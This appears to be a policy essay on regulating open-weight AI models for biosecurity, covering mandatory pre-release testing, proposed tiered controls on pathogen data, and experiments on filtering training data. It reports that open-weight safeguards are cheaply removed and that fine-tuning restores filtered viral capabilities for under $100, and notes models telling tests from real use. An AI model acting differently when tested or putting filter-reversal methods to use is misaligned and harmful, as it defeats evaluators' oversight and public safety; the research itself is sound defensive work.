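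But the same test can be harder for an open model to pass. Under one of Anthropic's options, the regulator could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards taken into account. A closed developer could point to its monitoring and its power to ban users, but an open developer would have to show that the model was safe even without safeguards. If the most capable models all have dangerous skills, mandatory testing could prevent anyone from releasing their weights, even though no law bans open weights as such.

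That difference follows from the claims about safeguards and monitoring, which are largely true, so it does not prove bad faith. It still means closed developers would gain an advantage at the frontier and the public would lose something. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Vetted access could preserve some of that research, but a regulator would then decide who counts as a researcher.

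### Fine-tuning after the test

Another objection is that a test examines the model its developer hands over, while an attacker will use an altered version. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. This reply is incomplete because, if attackers can easily remove a model's safeguards, testing it with them in place reveals little about what those attackers could do.

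Testers can examine a version of the model altered as an attacker might alter it. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of biological risk. OpenAI probably has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so this is a demanding test.

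The test still cannot cover methods that nobody has invented yet, and the company that wanted to release the model ran it. Bengio and colleagues say testing has also become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. A developer that later discovers such a capability can restrict a closed model but cannot recall released weights. For open weights, a regulator would therefore need a wide safety margin, or a staged release in which gradually larger groups use the model before anyone can download it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might also help, if a model that never learned it is harder to misuse after fine-tuning.

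### Developers who do not comply

The hardest objection concerns developers abroad. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that safeguards constrain only those who comply.

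MacCarthy replies that most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares a ban to gun control, which can work without disarming every criminal. His reply is fair if the aim is to reduce everyday misuse, but a few motivated people may be enough to cause a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues agree that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual users, but say that motivated people can still find copies.

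Amodei's case against a ban also counts against a purely American testing rule. If Moonshot refused to submit a model and the United States shut it out of the market, American businesses would be banned from using that model, which Amodei says does nothing to stop terrorists. He accepts that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

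MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of access to the American market, partly to give China a reason to negotiate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposes an American-led international forum that would use access to markets and frontier models in a similar way, according to Axios. The White House gave up some of this leverage in August 2026 when it told companies that its voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times. An American rule could still make Meta test a model before publishing its weights, but without China's agreement it would miss many of the models it most needs to cover.

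## The case for restricting a small class of dangerous biological data

A rule that requires testing models has to cover every developer who might publish one, including those abroad. Some biosecurity researchers would rather control the laboratory data that developers could use to train a model to design dangerous viruses, because far fewer people can produce that data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* article from February, proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of data about pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other causes of disease) and leave almost all other biological data open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) works out the details.

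Bloomfield and colleagues are concerned mostly with models that learn from DNA or protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text, rather than with chatbots. Biologists use these models to predict what a protein does or to design a new one, but Bloomfield and colleagues fear that the same models could also predict or generate more contagious versions of a virus.

### What more than 100 researchers endorsed

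The proposal grew out of a meeting in February 2025 that marked 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. Participants in the anniversary meeting wrote public appeals called "entreaties", each of which needed support from at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. More than 100 researchers endorsed one that called for preventing the use of AI to develop bioweapons, partly by controlling access to data.

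The 100 researchers endorsed the earlier appeal, which Bloomfield and colleagues then expanded into their own framework. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) and Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) both wrongly said that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself. Only four of the *Science* article's 12 authors had joined the appeal. One signatory, Jaime Yassif, describes the appeal as a call for a wide range of technical and policy measures. The endorsement is therefore good evidence that many experts want some control over data, but not that they agree with the framework's particular levels and rules.

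### Why they would control data and not models

Biologists routinely publish models for others to adapt. In *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of both papers, said that the benefits of this practice had kept people from applying security measures to the models, and that trying to do so looked "pretty intractable". She thinks data is easier to control because the most worrying kind is expensive to produce and requires a laboratory and expert staff.

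Pannu is mainly worried about terrorist groups and lone attackers. A government has little use for a weapon that would spread back to its own people. A small group might not care, and at present its members could download much of the relevant data anonymously.

Pannu distinguishes between sequence data and functional data. Sequence data records the order of the letters in a genetic code. Machines read it cheaply, and public archives hold petabytes of it (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Functional data records what a gene or protein does, often by showing what happens when researchers change it. It is much scarcer, and a model can learn more from it about cause and effect. The strictest rules in the proposal apply to functional data about viruses.

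### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from it. Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Researchers with an account | Logs of use, download limits, a record of the user's purpose |
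| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals reach new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Researchers with a verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Researchers with approval for a specific use | Work inside a trusted research environment |
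| BDL-4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains | Researchers who have passed screening in advance | A trusted research environment with further checks, such as facial recognition |

The names resemble those of the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling live microbes, but the scales don't correspond. An experiment in a biosafety level 3 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

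Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would fall under BDL-0, and that BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect dozens of laboratories at most, but she stresses that nobody keeps comprehensive figures. The percentage may also understate the effect on virologists. Archives hold so much sequence data from other organisms that virology could lose open access to most of its new data without much change in the overall percentage. Read literally, BDL-1 covers every new genome from a virus that infects an animal or a plant, including routine flu samples. "Narrow" fairly describes the top two levels but not BDL-1, although BDL-1 would require little more than a login.

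### One dataset from creation to publication

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how changes in a respiratory virus affect the protection existing vaccines provide. The results would help companies update the vaccines, but could also help someone make a virus that the vaccines don't protect against.

Before collecting any data, the head of the laboratory enters the virus family, the property the team will measure and the expected amount of data into a simple online tool. The tool returns a classification of BDL-3, which a university or regional committee reviews by a guaranteed deadline. The laboratory can appeal the committee's ruling to an independent body.

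The rules behind the tool would come from a Pathogen Data Board, a new public body of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Bloomfield and colleagues want it to be independent because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has run much of America's research oversight, also funds the research. They also want the rules to bind private companies, since many existing rules apply only to people with government grants.

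A university laboratory deposits its experimental data in a trusted research environment, a secure system where approved researchers can analyse data but not remove it. A scientist at another university asks to use the data to train a model that predicts when a vaccine will need updating. The scientist proves their identity, signs an agreement limiting the work to a public-interest project, and may have to take a biosecurity course. Reviewers approve this particular use. They should have to answer quickly, and the scientist could appeal against a refusal.

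The scientist then sends code to the data. The code runs on an isolated machine with no inbound internet connection and can read only the variables the project needs, provided as summaries rather than raw sequences where possible. The system logs the work and alerts staff to unusual behaviour, such as a sudden jump in someone's data use.

When the model is finished, staff check whatever the scientist wants to take out. They let accuracy figures and charts through, but would stop a dangerous sequence or a set of laboratory instructions. They also keep the weights, because Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of weights from models trained on high-hazard data. The scientist can publish the findings, but others cannot download the model, and anyone who wants to repeat the work must apply for access to the same environment.

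Medical researchers already work in this way. OpenSAFELY, a British platform set up in 2020, runs researchers' code on patient records that the researchers never see. An NIH notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists types of human data that need controlled access for as long as the data exist. Pannu contrasts this protection of individual patients with society's weak protection from pathogen data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that controlled data can still meet the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They would not, however, meet the Open Definition.

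The medical precedents do not show whether this would work for AI. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the existing environments have not hosted large training runs, which would need secure clusters of processors. Some of the safeguards in the table are also not ready. Hidden marks may not survive edits to the data, and systems that flag unusual behaviour lack good records of normal behaviour. For BDL-3, Bloomfield and colleagues also want hardware that hides the raw data even while researchers work on it, but they say this may be impossible to do durably.

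### Why existing data would stay public

The levels would apply only to new data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, says that trying to remove data already online would probably fail and could harm research and public health systems that depend on it. Pannu agrees that nobody could remove it all from the internet.

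Both also expect the most useful data to come later. Yassif says most of the data that future biological models will need does not exist yet. Pannu points to big new sources of money, including the Genesis Mission (a US government programme to train AI on scientific data) and the OpenAI Foundation's commitment to spend billions on datasets. If funders are about to pay for large, systematic experiments on dangerous viruses, it is easiest to decide who may see the results before anyone has posted them.

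The proposal therefore depends on future data helping an attacker much more than the data anyone can already download. If models can learn enough from existing archives, the restrictions will come too late to do much good.

### How closed data could support open models

Developers who want to publish a biological model can leave dangerous data out of its training. In early experiments with two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, this made them worse at tasks involving viruses. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing data if that data is on the web. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data would make this much harder, so developers could release weights with less worry and, for some models, simpler built-in safeguards.

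The data levels should appeal to people who care more about open weights than open data. Mandatory testing might stop a developer from publishing a capable model at all, whereas the levels would withhold a small amount of data so that most models could stay unrestricted. People who want fully open models would lose more, since a developer who trained on BDL-3 data could publish neither the data nor the weights.

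The argument relies on a close link between what a dataset contains and what a model learns from it. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matters most, because cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to work out how a virus will behave from its genome alone, but they acknowledge that this needs more testing. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if models can learn enough from sequences in bulk, the levels will need revising. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their scheme as a set of hypotheses and call for experiments that measure how adding or removing particular datasets changes a model's abilities. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* argues for the controls but says that "nobody is doing the empirical work" to confirm that the controls would gain meaningful time.

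If this assumption is wrong, the strongest protection would cover functional data while attackers trained models on public sequences, and even new sequences would require only a BDL-1 account.

### Delay during an outbreak

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers need it immediately. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic doubts that the restrictions would be lifted in time, using the early response to COVID-19 as an example. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus got into human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using this work to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a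 pandemic in March.

The genome would presumably have been BDL-1 data. But the academic thinks many of the later studies might have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel that might not even have met yet would then have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

This is a thought experiment, and virologists who already had approval could have kept working. But in the first weeks of an outbreak, nobody knows who will need the data. Pannu herself recalls that the Chinese researcher released the genome without asking the government's permission. The academic, who likes the proposal, wants a fast exception that does not wait for a committee. A rule could open the data automatically once a new virus starts spreading between people, and let a panel restrict later studies if necessary. However, data released under even a brief exception would stay public.

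### Who might lose access

Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Science* that biosecurity rules should not exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries, according to Newsmax. But trusted research environments are expensive, especially if they include the processors to train AI. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a shared platform, but suggest that user fees could cover the running costs. Those fees might exclude small laboratories, even if drug companies could easily afford them.

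NIH committees can take months to decide on a request for human genetic data, scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore promise deadlines and appeals, though deadlines help only if reviewers have enough staff to meet them.

A well-run system could also make access easier than it is now. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, says that researchers face incompatible access requirements. Judd proposes a single data-use agreement and a single federal system connecting the separate archives, with stricter controls only for sensitive data. A small American university might benefit, particularly if the system also provided computing power, but a laboratory in Kenya or Bolivia would still need the United States to grant it access.

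Some academics would have a career reason to avoid the system. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the same University of Virginia academic says promotion committees took years to start rewarding openly released software, and that most would not give similar credit for a controlled release. The remark is about models, but a scientist who restricts access to a dataset could face the same problem, because fewer people would use and cite it.

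### Where to draw the boundary

Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so developers make their own guesses about what to exclude. Yassif says it is still unclear whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader set of biological data.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing rules for being vague, including an American policy that makes scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. But they use the same phrase to define each level from BDL-1 to BDL-4. They expect the Board to replace it with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and amounts. Until those rules exist, laboratories cannot be sure what the levels would cover, and no one can say how much research the levels would slow down.

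Experts have managed a similar task on a small scale. For *BioTIER*, a test of which questions chatbots refuse, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 prompts about biology. They sorted the prompts into topics that a chatbot should refuse to discuss with general users, topics suitable for verified scientists, and topics that it should always discuss. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus. This suggests that experts can agree on many cases, but Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary of risk as a gradient. They could also leave out any prompt that divided the reviewers, whereas a data board would have to classify every dataset it received.

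### Copies held abroad

An American rule would not stop a laboratory in another country from running the same experiment and posting the results. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect governments to cooperate because none of them gains from spreading the ability to start a pandemic, and Pannu thinks that China has as much interest in preventing one as the United States does. They may be right about motives, but governments with the same interest can still disagree about which data is dangerous and who should decide, and a single public copy defeats the restriction for everyone.

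The controls would also work better against some attackers than others. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report which found that barriers to information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, but that states and well-funded groups might be immune to them. A state can pay for its own experiments, but Pannu's main concern is small groups, so this limitation matters less to the proposal. She thinks even minor barriers would make a difference to small groups, because anonymous download is the default today.

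### What governments have adopted

Support for the general idea has grown in Washington. In testimony to Congress in December 2025, Pannu (2025) recommended that the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy draw up a targeted framework for controlling biological data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, recommends a dedicated federal office to oversee biological data and wider use of access controls based on how sensitive a dataset is.

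They also want AI developers to disclose more about the biological data they train on. Open data advocates ask for similar disclosure, and it would also help a regulator, who can't tell whether a developer has used restricted data without knowing its sources. A separate recommendation is for a public-private institute with its own data and computing power, which could provide some of the infrastructure that trusted research environments need.

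The United States has not made the data levels law or a condition of funding. In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that bars federal money for the most dangerous experiments on pathogens. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists safeguarding the knowledge produced by high-risk experiments among the policy's aims but describes no tiers for data. The policy may still prevent some BDL-4 data from being created, because federally funded laboratories can't run the experiments that would produce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even on software that could design new pathogens, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved.

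A second policy, from 5 November, requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the order. That could stop somebody at the later step of turning a design into a physical virus, but it does not restrict the data.

If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write the first version of the rules, as it did for laboratory safety in the early days of genetic engineering. Congress does have a bill with a similar structure, the *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026*, which four senators introduced on 11 June. It would have the Energy Department build a single entry point to biological data for researchers who use AI. It calls for "tiered levels of cybersecurity safeguards and access controls", though its main purpose is to make data easier to find and use. The bill went to committee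 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

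## Whether leaving data out of training makes an open model safer

Restricting dangerous data helps only if models trained without it are less capable and stay that way after other people fine-tune them. Since 2025, several teams have tested this by leaving selected material out of training and then trying to restore the missing ability.

### Why ignorance might outlast a refusal

A chatbot that refuses to discuss a virus usually learned the facts about it in pre-training, before its developer fine-tuned it to decline certain requests. An attacker only has to undo the fine-tuning to get those facts. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models proved "pretty trivial and low-cost".

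Developers have also tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase knowledge rather than hide it, but its effects are usually shallow. One explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the underlying abilities mostly intact, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

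If a model never saw the material in training, removing its safeguards won't expose it. An attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable documents, computing power and some skill. How much of each is needed varies enormously between experiments.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports the most detailed test of data filtering on language models. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The comparison model learned from 550 billion unfiltered tokens. The others had the same design and learned from the same number of tokens, but the team first removed documents related to biological weapons from their training data.

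An AI model helped compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. The strict filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A lighter version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

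The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can easily score well on such tests without having the knowledge. On the original set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

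| Model | Biothreat questions, options shown (%) | Biothreat questions, options hidden (%) | Academic knowledge, MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Lighter filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They lost little or nothing on general tests.

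The researchers then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject. The filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. They also attacked models protected by "circuit breaking", a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics. Those models soon performed as well as the unfiltered one, and even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text weakened their protection.

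EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, claims only "resistance". The team does not expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes it will be enough against attackers who have little data. Stephen Casper went further in comments published by the University of Oxford (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim is too strong, because the filtered models' scores rose under attack.

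Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the processor time for one such run costs about $50 and conclude that anyone could reverse the filter for under $100. Full reversal might cost somewhat more, since the filtered models had not caught up when the run ended. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The datasets and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling genuinely dangerous material might take rarer expertise.

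The filter was much weaker when the prompt supplied the facts: the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when each question came with the abstract of a relevant paper. Circuit breaking helped here, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could have run the same search, so the model might add little. That seems right when the user only needs to look up a fact, but less so when a capable model can explain a paper to a novice.

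Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference depends on how much a behaviour relies on precise facts. A model needs no special knowledge to be abusive, but it learns virology from a small share of the documents. Their experiment covered only biology. Hacking skills probably overlap far more with ordinary programming, so a filter might struggle to remove them without also removing programming skills.

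### Other experiments on language models

Anthropic's test is harder to interpret. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which a classifier had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe the models only as "medium" in size. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing:

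$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose, but the results for mathematics were noisy. The unfiltered model knew so little about these weapons that the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows a lot. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier does not always make a better filter. Their most accurate one, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck documents that a cheaper one had flagged. The model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They had measured the classifiers' accuracy on AI-written documents, which may differ too much from real web pages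 to show how well the classifiers filter them.

Rathi and Radford tested a filter that hides individual words, because discarding whole documents also loses the harmless text in them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In the largest model, hiding only the medical words reduced skill with medical text to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding whole documents reduced it to the level reached with about one-thirtieth. Hiding words slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

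The advantage under attack was smaller. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to overcome the hiding of medical words as to overcome a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many to overcome the filtering of whole documents. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than ten times over other defences.

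Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report an even faster recovery. They also used medicine, and removed the most medical documents until a fifth of the tokens were gone. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model at predicting such papers. Glarou and Jaggi then tried adjusting the weights at regular intervals during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This did little damage to general ability and somewhat more to biology. The attacker now needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many, but that was still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in pre-training.

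The gap between 100,000 tokens and more than 300 million is probably due largely to what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which a model can answer reliably only if it has learned the facts. The second test is closer to what an attacker who wants usable knowledge would need, though neither measures whether a model could help someone carry out a real project.

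### ESM3, Evo 2 and the biology models

Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a list of controlled pathogens and toxins. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Maiwald and colleagues report that filtering made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly worse for other proteins.

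Two teams have tried to reverse the filtering in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy on viruses that infect people and a second, for comparison, on viruses that infect bacteria. They tested both on 12 human viruses that neither had seen. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses predicted the genomes slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

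Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity. On this test, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, while the copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59. Fine-tuning therefore restored some of the ability, but not enough to match an existing specialised tool, which scored 0.8.

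*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes a quicker reversal. Their team fine-tuned Evo 2 on relatives of an excluded type of virus, and in less than an hour on one processor the model also became better at predicting the excluded type. They found useful signals in the hidden layers of the model before fine-tuning too, so the filter may never have kept everything out. The underlying paper, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, describes rapid recovery only "in some cases".

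Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could say what share of the lost ability had come back. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, solved this in October 2026 by training their own filtered and unfiltered models. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their narrowest filter removed the proteins of viruses that infect people. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them.

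The filters mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory results. At 3 billion weights, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for others. Filtering also had a larger effect in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

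The losses behind these averages varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss. Filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations for the family that includes influenza. A developer's claim that a model was trained without data on a virus can therefore be true even if the model handles that virus about as well as an unfiltered model would.

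Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 processor-hours and cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, restoring the 650-million-weight model cost about $15, and the 150-million-weight model about $1. Maiwald and colleagues say the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But restoring even the 3-billion-weight model took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pre-training.

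The study is limited because the team trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. The cost also excludes finding and preparing the data, although most data of this kind is public.

Some of these researchers have also taken a side in the policy debate. Black and five colleagues, who wrote the Evo 2 study, all helped write the proposal for tiers of pathogen data, and two of the six worked on the October study. The finding that filtering alone fails helps their case for controlling data. But Wei's team independently reached a similar conclusion, and the October study's direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered models is hard to dismiss.

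### When the missing data is public

The people who reversed these filters all had suitable data. If an attacker can download what the developer left out, filtering does little more than force them to fine-tune the model. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Fine-tuning has taken time and skill, but AI coding agents may make it easier.

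An attacker who cannot get the data is in a much worse position. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well, and that data from other families did not readily make up for its absence. In the models with 650 million weights, they also found that removing some families from the training data had little effect on predictions for the rest. This suggests that restricting a narrow set of data could work without making models worse at other biology.

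Other results suggest that an attacker could restore part of the removed ability using only data that a narrow restriction leaves public. The recovery that Wei's team describes used data on relatives of the excluded virus, so restricting one species while its close relatives stay public may achieve little. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which their filter had never excluded. This closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one in predicting viral mutations, but only 33% on a separate set of tests. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind.

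Controls on data depend in turn on keeping restricted data out of the training of open models. If an approved developer trained a model on restricted measurements and published the weights, anyone could use much of what the model had learned from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar the export of such weights.

The proposed tiers would cover only new data, so they would not restrict the sequences left out of ESM3 and Evo 2, which are already public. The tiers could still protect future functional data. However, the experiments described here removed genetic and protein sequences, so they do not show how hard it would be to restore an ability that depends on functional data.

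Language models are harder to protect by leaving data out of training, because much of the relevant text is already in journals and on the web. A filter would mainly hinder people who cannot assemble a good collection of that text or who never try to. Filtering may be worthwhile because it takes less than 1% of the compute, but it would not justify publishing a model that experts could use to cause a catastrophe.

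The cost of training also limits how much protection a filter can give. Someone with the code and the missing documents could train an unfiltered copy. One of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, which would cost roughly $31,000 at the $2 an hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3. No filter on a model of that size can stop an attacker who has the data and that much money. Training a frontier model costs far more, so a filter could protect it better if reversing the filter also costs more.

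### What a published filter gives away

If the developer of a fully open model publishes the filtered training data and the original collection is also public, anyone can compare the two and list what is missing. The filter itself can reveal more, because someone looking for dangerous documents can use the same classifier that the developer used to find and discard them.

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, training data and filter code but withheld the documents they had removed. Withholding them may offer limited protection, because someone with the code and the original web pages could run the filter again. The risk was small in this case because the team was filtering a harmless stand-in, which EleutherAI says is why it could be relatively open. The biology teams were more cautious. Black and colleagues left some details out of their paper and kept their code private. Maiwald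 and colleagues withheld their models, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code.

A precise filter discards less harmless text than a crude one, but its list of removals is a better guide to the dangerous documents. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed roughly 35 million documents from the main stage of training, and in one test fewer than half of the documents flagged by its word list were relevant. Someone searching the removed documents would still have a lot of sorting to do. Ordinary cleaning also helps hide safety removals. Ai2 discarded more than half of its PDFs for many reasons, so comparing the collection before and after would not single out those removed for safety.

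Some of the methods that protect models best also make the training data hardest to publish. In one version of their method, Rathi and Radford replaced each hidden word with a marker. Publishing such a dataset would show readers where every word was hidden, often with enough surrounding text to find the original. Glarou and Jaggi train on the removed documents to suppress them, so a developer who used their method on a dangerous subject could not publish the full training data without publishing the dangerous documents.

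Keeping a filter secret also means that outsiders have to take it on trust. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter their data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. The Open Source AI Definition requires the full code for processing data, which seems to include the code for a safety filter. A developer could instead publish the retained data and the amount removed, and let vetted auditors inspect the filter. Outsiders could then search the retained data for dangerous material that the filter had missed, but without the filter's code the system might not qualify as open source.

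### An experiment that would show how long the protection lasts

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether protection improves as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models took more computing power and a larger share of their original training tokens to restore, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the number of tokens needed to undo ordinary filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 in the smallest model to 100,000 in the largest. Among the filtered models in these experiments whose size is public, the largest was the version of Evo 2 that two teams attacked. It had 7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading open-weight models.

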